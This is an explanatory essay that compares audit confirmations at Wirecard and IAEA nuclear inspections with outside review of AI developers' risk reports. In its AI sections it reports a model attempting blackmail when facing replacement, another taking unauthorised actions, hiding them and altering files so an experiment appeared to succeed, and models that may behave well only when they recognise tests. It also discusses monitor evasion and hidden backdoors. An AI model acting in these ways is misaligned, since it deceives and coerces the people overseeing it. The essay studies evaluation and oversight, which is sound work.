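Auditors can check a company's bank balance with a simple and powerful test called confirmation, in which the auditor writes to the bank and the bank replies directly to the auditor. The international standard on confirmations, ISA 505, requires the auditor to control the whole exchange, including choosing whom to ask and sending the request. If the company supplies the address or carries the reply, it could replace the bank's answer with its own.

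The PCAOB's revised standard on confirmations, AS 2310, applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. It requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties, or to obtain reliable evidence by directly accessing information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains. For instance, auditors might view the account in the bank's own system, provided they know the system is genuine.

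### Wirecard's missing 1.9 billion euros

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the country's leading share index, in 2018. Much of its reported profit came from Asia, where it said partner firms processed payments on its behalf. It said a trustee managed large amounts of the money from this business in escrow accounts, as security. The accounts were therefore important evidence for the profits as well as the cash, because if the money was missing, the business said to have earned it might not exist either.

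The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts through fiscal year 2018. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that EY had failed for at least three years to ask OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for Wirecard, to confirm the balances directly. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard.

Wirecard had chosen the trustee, so his statement and Wirecard's accounts could easily have had a common origin. His confirmations were also secondhand claims about what a bank held. They may still have looked like independent evidence because he was formally an outsider.

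Journalists' reports about suspicious transactions led Wirecard's supervisory board to hire another firm, KPMG, for a special investigation in October 2019. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the revenue from the partner business between 2016 and 2018 was real, or verify about a billion euros in the escrow accounts. It also complained that documents had arrived late or not at all. Wirecard announced that the investigation had found no incriminating evidence of the alleged accounting fraud.

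In its announcement, Wirecard treated KPMG's failure to find proof of fraud as proof of honesty. KPMG had not established whether the money existed. The delays were also evidence against Wirecard, because a company that really has a billion euros in a bank can usually get the bank to confirm it within days, and Wirecard's share price and reputation depended on that confirmation.

By then, Wirecard claimed that a new trustee had moved the money to two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. EY received documents that appeared to confirm the balances. In June 2020, the banks themselves told EY that the documents were false and that Wirecard had no such accounts. On June 18, Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm 1.9 billion euros, about a quarter of the company's total assets. Four days later it said the money probably did not exist, and on June 25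 it filed for insolvency. The Philippine central bank said none of the money had entered the country's financial system.

The banks suspected that junior employees had helped with the forgeries. The Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on one of the documents. An auditor can therefore receive a false confirmation from a real bank employee, and even visiting a branch will not help if the employee he meets is involved in the forgery. He is safer if he contacts the bank's central confirmation department, using contact details the company did not supply, and asks it to check the bank's own ledger.

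EY called the Wirecard affair an elaborate fraud by many parties around the world and said even very thorough audits may not uncover such a conspiracy. This defence is reasonable for the forged Philippine documents, at least for a while, but much weaker for the years in Singapore, because a letter to the bank would have been an ordinary step. Germany's audit regulator fined EY 500,000 euros in 2023 and barred it for two years from accepting new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, denied wrongdoing at his trial in Munich and claimed the business had been real and others had stolen its proceeds.

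Under the standards of the time, auditors were already supposed to prefer independent sources and direct replies. Those standards failed at Wirecard because the auditor accepted weaker evidence for several years while the claimed balances grew.

### Correct and complete nuclear declarations

An auditor can find out whether a bank account exists by asking the right bank. Nuclear inspectors often have no comparable third party to ask. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations.

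For the declared material, the inspectors keep accounts much as a financial auditor would. They weigh and analyse it, install seals and cameras, and compare the results with the operator's books. The basic calculation is:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90 kilograms left. If the inspectors find only 82, 8 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is the amount at which the IAEA considers it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. In a real plant, some of the difference may come from measurement errors or from material stuck in the pipes, so the inspectors also have to estimate how large a difference such causes could produce.

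This calculation tests whether a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. If a government runs a second, undeclared plant on undeclared uranium, the declared plant's books will still balance.

#### Iraq in 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material where it was supposed to be. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, including access to places Iraq had not declared. The inspectors then discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons.

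Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to the rooms the inspectors had visited. Ordinary inspections focused on agreed points where declared material was stored or processed, so inspectors did not normally look into neighbouring buildings. Inspecting the same rooms more often would not have revealed the secret work.

Iraq continued to conceal the programme after the war. In June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away large pieces of enrichment equipment, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The following month, Iraq admitted that it had enriched uranium. The inspectors succeeded because they had intelligence about where to look and the right to go there, and because the equipment was too large to hide quickly.

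#### North Korea in 1992

Inspectors used tiny traces of material to show that North Korea had misreported its plutonium production. The country brought its inspection agreement into force in April 1992 and sent the IAEA its first declaration in May. It said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams.

The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon to collect dust. Laboratories could then estimate when someone had separated the plutonium. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241, with half of it decaying in about 14.3 years. If no americium was left after separation, the ratio between the two after t years is approximately:

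americium-241 / plutonium-241 = e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 / 14.3

After one year, there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three years about 16. If all the plutonium had come from a single operation in 1990, the samples should have indicated roughly the same date, but they indicated at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, so there was probably more plutonium somewhere else.

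North Korea controlled the building, the operating records and the inspectors' access to both. But its officials could not change how fast plutonium decays, and they probably did not expect anyone to learn so much from dust. To defeat the test, they would have had to remove nearly every trace of the earlier work from a plant full of pipes and radioactive equipment.

The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing, because a few specks can reveal the age of a batch but not its size. To find out more, the IAEA wanted to examine two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. American satellite images suggested that North Korea had tried to disguise the sites. The United States was not a neutral source, but the IAEA's own samples also indicated that undeclared waste existed.

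In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, saying that they were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. In March it announced that it would leave the treaty, although it suspended the withdrawal in June. Inspectors never established how much plutonium it had separated by 1992. The refusal was strong evidence that the sites mattered, but it could not replace the measurements the inspectors would have taken there.

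### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA already had the legal right to check whether declarations were complete, but its routine inspections gave it few ways to do so. In 1997 its governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an optional supplement to countries' existing inspection agreements. More than 140 countries have since brought an additional protocol into force.

Governments that accept the protocol must declare uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site, as well as their nuclear material. They must also report exports of certain equipment, and the IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm what it received. To hide a plant, a government then has to keep many kinds of information consistent, some of which other governments hold. An inspector can ask,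 for example, why a country mines more uranium than its declared plants could use.

The protocol also gives inspectors more physical access. They can normally visit a place on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on a nuclear site and want to see another building there. They can take environmental samples, as they did at Yongbyon. If the protocol had applied in Iraq in the 1980s, inspectors could have asked to enter the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha.

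IAEA inspectors still cannot go wherever they like. To visit a place that a country has not declared, they generally need a question or an inconsistency to resolve, and they normally have to let the government explain first. The government can also restrict what they see to protect commercial or military secrets. Inspectors also need a reason to look in a particular place, which may come from satellite images, trade records or foreign intelligence. A small plant that leaves no trace in any of these could escape notice for a long time.

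The IAEA adjusts its yearly conclusions to the access it has had. For a country with both a standard agreement and the protocol, it can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use if it has checked for signs of undeclared material and activities and found none. For a country with only the standard agreement, it concludes that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. Readers can tell from this wording whether inspectors looked for undeclared plants or only checked the records of declared ones. Before 1991, a reader of the IAEA's favourable findings on Iraq could easily have taken them to cover the whole country.

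A government can also withdraw access. Iran applied the protocol for several years but stopped in February 2021, and inspectors lost access to the records and camera footage they had used to track its centrifuge production. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had made. If inspectors return after such a gap, they can count the machines Iran shows them, but they have to use Iran's own records to reconstruct what was made and moved in the meantime.

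## What AI developers report and what reviewers could confirm

An outside reviewer can check an AI company's risk report against their own tests of any model they are able to test, much as a nuclear inspector can compare a government's declaration with dust from the plant. But the report also describes how the company trained the model, what its staff think of it and what its monitors have caught, and the reviewer depends on the company for that information.

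### From test results to a level of risk

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a chapter on misalignment, meaning that a model has aims or habits its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic reaches the rating in stages. It first claims that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. It then considers known misbehaviour, harmful aims that might appear only in certain situations, and harmful aims that might always be present but unnoticed. Finally, it estimates how likely its safeguards are to stop a model from causing a catastrophe.

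Anthropic calls severe misalignment that is always present but unnoticed "very unlikely" and gives four reasons. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on either its experience with earlier models or its tests of how the new models behave. It considers it only "somewhat unlikely" based on either its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial or its analysis of the training it actually used. No single reason supports "very unlikely", so that conclusion depends on combining them.

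Suppose each of the four kinds of evidence had a 30 percent chance of looking reassuring even if the model had such aims. If their errors were independent, all four would look reassuring less than 1 percent of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). If a single cause could make all four misleading, the figure could be as high as 30 percent. For example, models might behave well whenever they recognise a test, which would have made the earlier models look safe too. Anthropic lists among the chapter's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

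The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment. The review may catch mistakes, but it is hardly independent, because Anthropic trained Claude.

Anthropic had less evidence about the danger that AI will automate AI research, because its best tests had become too easy. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products, and that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. An auditor with access to the company's systems could count the code, but checking the effect on speed is much harder because it requires estimating how fast the same people would have worked without Claude.

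| Evidence in a risk report | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Tests of a released model | Repeat them, if the company has described the settings |
| Tests of an unreleased model | Repeat them only if the company lets him use the model |
| Staff surveys | Read the answers and interview staff, if the company agrees |
| Monitoring of internal use | Try to evade the monitors or sample the logs, if the company agrees |
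| How the company trained the model | Question staff and inspect records, since the finished model gives few clues |
| The final rating | Redo the reasoning from the stated evidence |

Reviewers have begun to test AI developers' monitoring. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, which METR published in March 2026. In October, METR reported the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. These exercises show how a model could escape notice, but not whether one already has.

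### The pilot of 2025

Anthropic published its first report of this kind in October 2025, as practice for future obligations under its own safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting its successors' training data.

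Most of the argument concerned Claude Opus 4. The three main claims were that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on more than the published text. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, samples of data from its behaviour tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR had also measured the length of software tasks that the model could complete.

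METR could learn little from any of this about how Anthropic had trained the model, so it sent the company an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions to confirm or deny with a short explanation. METR had first used one with OpenAI that summer. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its test results for GPT-5.

One item on Anthropic's checklist was that training had not quietly reduced the abilities METR wanted to measure. Another was that nobody had penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought. Such penalties might have taught the model to cheat without writing about it, which would make a chain of thought that mentions no bad intentions much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

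A company that wanted to deceive METR could give false answers on the checklist, just as managers can make false statements in the letter they sign for a financial auditor. METR tried to make this riskier by asking Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object. METR also asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the answers.

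Anthropic asked on its internal messaging system for volunteers to be interviewed, and let METR contact other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one employee. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can contradict a false answer only on matters they know about.

Anthropic revised parts of its report after METR asked follow-up questions. The company had first said that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, and if employees believed it too, interviewing them would not have exposed it.

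METR could not verify everything Anthropic told it. Anthropic had estimated the increase in "effective compute" between models, meaning how much more computation would have produced the same improvement if the algorithms had stayed the same. This estimate helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. Anthropic explained its method and supplied further details, but METR had no direct way to check the numbers. METR also had to rely on Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a sabotage-related breach of the company's safety policy.

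METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 would struggle to conceal a harmful motive because it would have to work out how to do so without writing anything down. METR replied that training could have made concealment a habit, so the model might not need to work it out.

METR also thought that Anthropic had overrated a test of its auditing methods, in which auditors found a hidden flaw that researchers had deliberately given a model. The flaw was so broad and strange that METR was not surprised they found it, and their success was little evidence that auditors would notice a rare or subtle one.

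Anthropic also said it had found no concerning incidents of various kinds. METR recommended that the company put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers. Without that effort, finding no incidents is only weak evidence that none occurred.

The published review contains nine minor and three significant objections. An earlier version had 17 minor and six significant ones, and Anthropic changed the report to address many of them. A reader of only the final documents could easily underestimate how much the two sides had disagreed.

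### Two reviews in the spring of 2026

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw an unredacted version and used some of its own unreleased test results (METR 2026, full review). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible.

METR had more doubts about the evidence this time. It suspected that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment assessment because the model recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more like it. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

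Public use is good evidence against frequent or obvious misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence about how a model would act inside Anthropic, because customers cannot give the model the chance to alter the company's safety research or its successor's training data.

Two months later, METR published its review of the argument that relied on Anthropic's staff survey. Besides the missing answer and the crude answer options, METR criticised the small sample and pointed to its own earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of that research. Showing that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher did not rule this out.

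METR accepted Anthropic's rating in all three of these reviews, but the ratings alone don't show whether METR thought the company's evidence supported them. In the first review, METR thought it did. In the third, it thought the evidence was inadequate and relied on other information.

That spring, METR also wrote its own risk assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The report covers the danger that AI agents used inside these companies might run without their developers' permission. Auditors who write their own assessment can choose the questions, so they are less likely to overlook a danger that the company left out, but they still need the company's information to answer those questions.

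### The reviews of autumn 2026

METR's access differed considerably between its two reviews of the August Risk Report. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review of the misalignment chapter as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to it before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and had access only to the company's internal version of the report.

In reviewing the section on automated research, METR could draw on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It interviewed researchers and received test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's forecasts, and detailed internal data on training and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with the review on November 5.

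METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. By this measure, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

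METR measured how quickly test scores were rising, whatever the cause, and its data included newer models. Its result therefore does not directly contradict Anthropic's August statement that AI had probably not doubled the company's research speed. Even if scores had risen twice as fast as before, AI would have caused only part of the speedup.

METR also collected estimates from Anthropic's staff through informal polls and interviews. Those who used the most capable internal model thought that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason not to use such estimates to measure progress. People may overestimate how much an assistant helps them, especially if they rarely do the same task without it. Even if 12 were accurate, it would not mean that models improved 12 times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run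 and share a limited number of chips.

METR called it only plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, according to a quotation in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her statement was not limited to the July models, so the two are compatible, but they show how much judgement the rating required even from people who had seen the evidence or worked with those who had.

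Readers outside Anthropic and METR cannot see the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

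### Four levels of assurance

"Reviewed" can mean that someone read one document or spent 11 weeks inside a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), meant to show how much confidence an audit's methods and access can justify. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system's properties. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. They recommended this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

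At AAL-3, auditors would rely on even fewer assumptions and examine the company's systems and decision-making more fully. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they call for research and trial audits to make both feasible.

The 2025 pilot fits AAL-1 fairly well, although METR's request for staff interviews was a step toward AAL-2. The autumn 2026 investigation came closer to AAL-2, but it covered only how much AI was speeding up research and wasn't a general audit of Anthropic's safety and security.

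Ruling out deception would be much harder. A company could give the auditor a weaker model than the one its staff use, leave a training run off its list, or remove embarrassing logs before the audit. To rule this out, the auditor would have to confirm that the model being tested was the one staff use, and obtain a full list of models and training runs, in a form the company could not edit.

Auditors can have difficulty even matching model names. The Indian Express reports that METR knew Anthropic's unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and understood that the company used different codenames internally. An auditor who overhears an employee use a model's internal name may not know whether they have examined that model.

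Data on computing power could help auditors check whether a company's records are complete. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power. An auditor could add up what the declared projects used and compare the total with what the company's chips could have supplied, much as nuclear inspectors check plutonium stocks. A large undeclared training run would leave a gap between the two figures. But this method could miss slight retraining of a model before a test, which takes very little computing power, or a rewritten survey result, which takes none.

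An accurate conclusion can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. METR agreed in November that the risk was low, but its agreement applied to the models as of mid-July. By November, Anthropic had finished training Model 3 and Model 4.

### When an outsider runs the test again

AI evaluators can often repeat a developer's tests, and if they get access early enough, they can do so before the model is released to the public. METR did pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

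A developer and an outside reviewer can reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if somebody built expensive software around it, for example to run 1,000 attempts and choose the most common answer. Both statements could be true, because Anthropic described the model in ordinary use and METR asked what it could do with an almost unlimited budget. METR's question is more useful for judging the danger from a determined and well-funded user.

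Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's advice to other developers. Anthropic says test results can also change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on the order of the answers. It recommends documenting the test conditions so that others can reproduce the results, which an outsider cannot do from a percentage alone.

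The estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended on which models were included. Mowshowitz reports that the company had put it at about 1.7 in an earlier system card, and that METR reached 1.9 with newer internal models included. He writes that with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. An outsider could test every public model perfectly and still not know whether METR was right. METR had access to more information, but it got the unreleased models' scores from Anthropic.

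### Models that recognise a test

Repeating a test is also much less useful if the model recognizes it. In a 2025 experiment, researchers let AI models read the emails of a fictional company that was about to replace them. Under one set of conditions, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. According to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), Anthropic reported in May 2026 that several later models never attempted blackmail in the original test, but warned that prior knowledge of the test could have affected the result.

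The experiment had been public for about a year, so descriptions of it could easily have entered the training data of later models. A score of zero may mean that the new training made the models less willing to blackmail people in general, or that they learnt the right answer to this test. Repeating the test would not show which explanation is correct.

Suppose a safe model never misbehaves, and an unsafe one misbehaves in 20 percent of runs when it does not recognise the test. An unsafe model that never recognised the test would have only about a 1 percent chance of getting through 20 runs without misbehaving (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). If an auditor initially thought a model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, 20 such runs without misbehaviour could make them nearly 99 percent sure that it was safe.

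Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an unsafe model recognises this test every time and behaves well throughout. The probability that an unsafe model produces 20 clean runs rises to about 51 percent:

P(20 clean runs | unsafe) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.506

After the same 20 runs, the auditor would now be only about 66 percent sure that the model was safe. Thousands more runs would never raise that above 67 percent. He would learn more from several tests that differ enough for the model to recognise some and not others.

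It is hard to measure how often models recognise tests. Reviewers can search the chain of thought for remarks such as "this may be an evaluation", but METR warned in the pilot review that Opus 4 might have learnt to recognise a test without reasoning about it, so the number of such remarks is best treated as a minimum. METR recommended testing directly whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use, perhaps after training it to do this as well as possible. A model that fails even after such training probably cannot recognise the tests reliably, but one that succeeds may not use the ability.

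Auditors can also look at how a model behaves in real work, where there are fewer signs of a test. METR did this informally when it considered the public use of Opus 4.6. For a model that only Anthropic's employees use, the equivalent evidence is in the company's logs, so the auditor again depends on those logs being complete.

This problem affects bad results less than good ones. Exame reports that in a later set of simulations, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised action in 19 of 20 runs of one research scenario and concealed it in 11 of them. In one run it altered files so that an experiment appeared to have worked. If the model suspected a test, it still took these actions. But the researchers had selected scenarios to find failures, and they warned that 20 runs per model could not support a general safety ranking. Their results show that the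 behaviour can occur, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

### Who found the errors

Developers sometimes correct their own reports, and how an error was found can reveal a lot about the checks. Anthropic's corrections in 2025 and 2026 show how often a reviewer played some part.

| Error | Who found it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic called the training pressure on the chain of thought negligible (2025) | Anthropic, after METR asked for details |
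| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one (February 2026) | METR |
| Anthropic's search for break-ins missed a set of test runs (July 2026) | Anthropic, while collecting material for METR |
| Filters against biological weapons did not cover contractor chats for 11 months | Disclosed by Anthropic in August 2026 |

Anthropic caught the first error before publication and later described the pressure on the chain of thought in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report contains a further disclosure about training that exposed the chain of thought to grading. Reviewers should therefore ask whether each new model's training did this instead of relying on an earlier answer.

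The gap in the filters affected a risk rating as well as a description. Anthropic later had to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is. Anyone who relied on the original rating had trusted a safeguard that did not cover everything it was supposed to.

The missing test runs show how a company can check a correction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first used an AI agent to find the relevant runs, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In the wider search that followed, the company scanned all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan.

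The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is useful evidence that it works, but four is a small number. A search that missed 30 percent of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). All four also happened in cybersecurity tests that the same contractor had built, so finding them again is weaker evidence that the search would detect a different kind of incident.

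Publishing many corrections can make a company look more careless than one that has none to publish because it lets nobody check its reports.

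## Who decides what the auditor may see and publish

An auditor can confirm every document he receives and still reach a wrong conclusion, because the auditee may have chosen which documents to send. Historians of the Soviet Union have had this problem with the archives that Russia opened after 1991.

In 1992, Boris Yeltsin's government released secret Communist Party papers that it had found while searching for material against the party. The papers are good evidence of particular decisions, but a historian can't use them to estimate how much of the leaders' work concerned repression, because the government wasn't looking for papers on other subjects, such as housing.

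Russia has since closed many files again. Military prosecutors ended an investigation of the Katyn massacre in 2004 and classified the decision that explained why. Russia refused to show the decision even to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2013 that Russia had failed to cooperate. In 2014 a government commission decided to keep many Soviet secret police files secret until 2044. The microfilms Harrison used for his study of plan fraud remain available because they are in California.

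Historians can still look for signs of missing records, such as gaps in the file numbers or a released reply to an unreleased letter. They also have to ask whether the closed files could change their conclusions. The order of March 1940 is enough to show that the Politburo approved the Katyn shootings. But someone who wants to know what Russian investigators later learnt about the men who carried them out needs the closed files.

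### Access, information and time

AI companies also decide how much of a model an outsider can examine. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide an evaluator's access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. Too little of any of these can produce a false negative, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

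With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who tries 500 times has about a 61 percent chance of never seeing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

An auditor with grey-box access may be able to see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which lets him estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. He may also be able to retrain the model on his own data, which can bring out abilities that otherwise stay hidden. White-box access lets him read and change the model's internal computations. Researchers have used such methods to find hidden harmful behaviour in openly available models, but according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a company's closed model.

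The version of the model an evaluator tests also affects the results. A public version may refuse a dangerous request because of its safety training or a filter, and the evaluator could mistake the refusal for inability. Companies can prevent this mistake by supplying a version without that training and switching off the filters.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish information about the training data, how the model is deployed, and the company's own tests and safeguards. An evaluator who doesn't know which tools and instructions the company gives the model may test a weaker system than the one customers use. A company can share anything from a yes-or-no statement about its own tests to full transcripts. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is reassuring only if the internal tests were good, which an outsider cannot tell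 from the statement.

Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but have little time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. But during a longer evaluation, the company may keep changing the model and release a version the evaluator didn't test.

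Extra access of one kind only partly makes up for too little of another. An evaluator who has every training document but can only ask the model questions will still struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Similarly, an evaluator who has only three days can make little use of thousands of pages of documents.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels. AL1 gives evaluators black-box access and minimal information, AL2 gives them grey-box access and substantial information, and AL3 gives them white-box access and comprehensive information. They think AI companies could clearly provide AL2 today. They worked from public sources, so companies may already have given some evaluators more than this in private.

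The levels describe what evaluators can see, but not what they can publish. Even AL3 access would do little for the public if the company could block an unfavourable report.

### The companies' reasons for secrecy

Deep access is risky for a company. An outsider can use the probabilities in a model's output to work out details of the model's design, and notes on how to get around its safeguards would help an attacker. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with familiar methods, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and reading rooms on the company's premises.

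Some precautions would also make the audit worse. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees watch the evaluators work. An employee who wanted to tell an evaluator about a problem might then have to do it in front of a colleague. For similar reasons, the ICRC normally insisted on speaking to prisoners of war in private.

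Evaluators also have information to protect, because a company that sees their test questions in advance can train the model to answer them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call it a "mutual privacy problem" when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. Working inside the company can make this problem worse, since the evaluators may have to run their tests on the company's computers.

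The hardest disputes are over information that is both commercially valuable and relevant to the risk. Anthropic regards details of its computing power and training as sensitive, according to Infobae, but METR has needed such details to judge whether one model could be much more capable than its predecessor.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major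 redactions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

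Anthropic places evaluators in three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

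A company with the right to approve reports before publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose it commissions ten reports, five favourable and five unfavourable, and approves all the favourable ones but only two of the others. The public sees five favourable reports out of seven, and would need a list of all ten to notice the selection.

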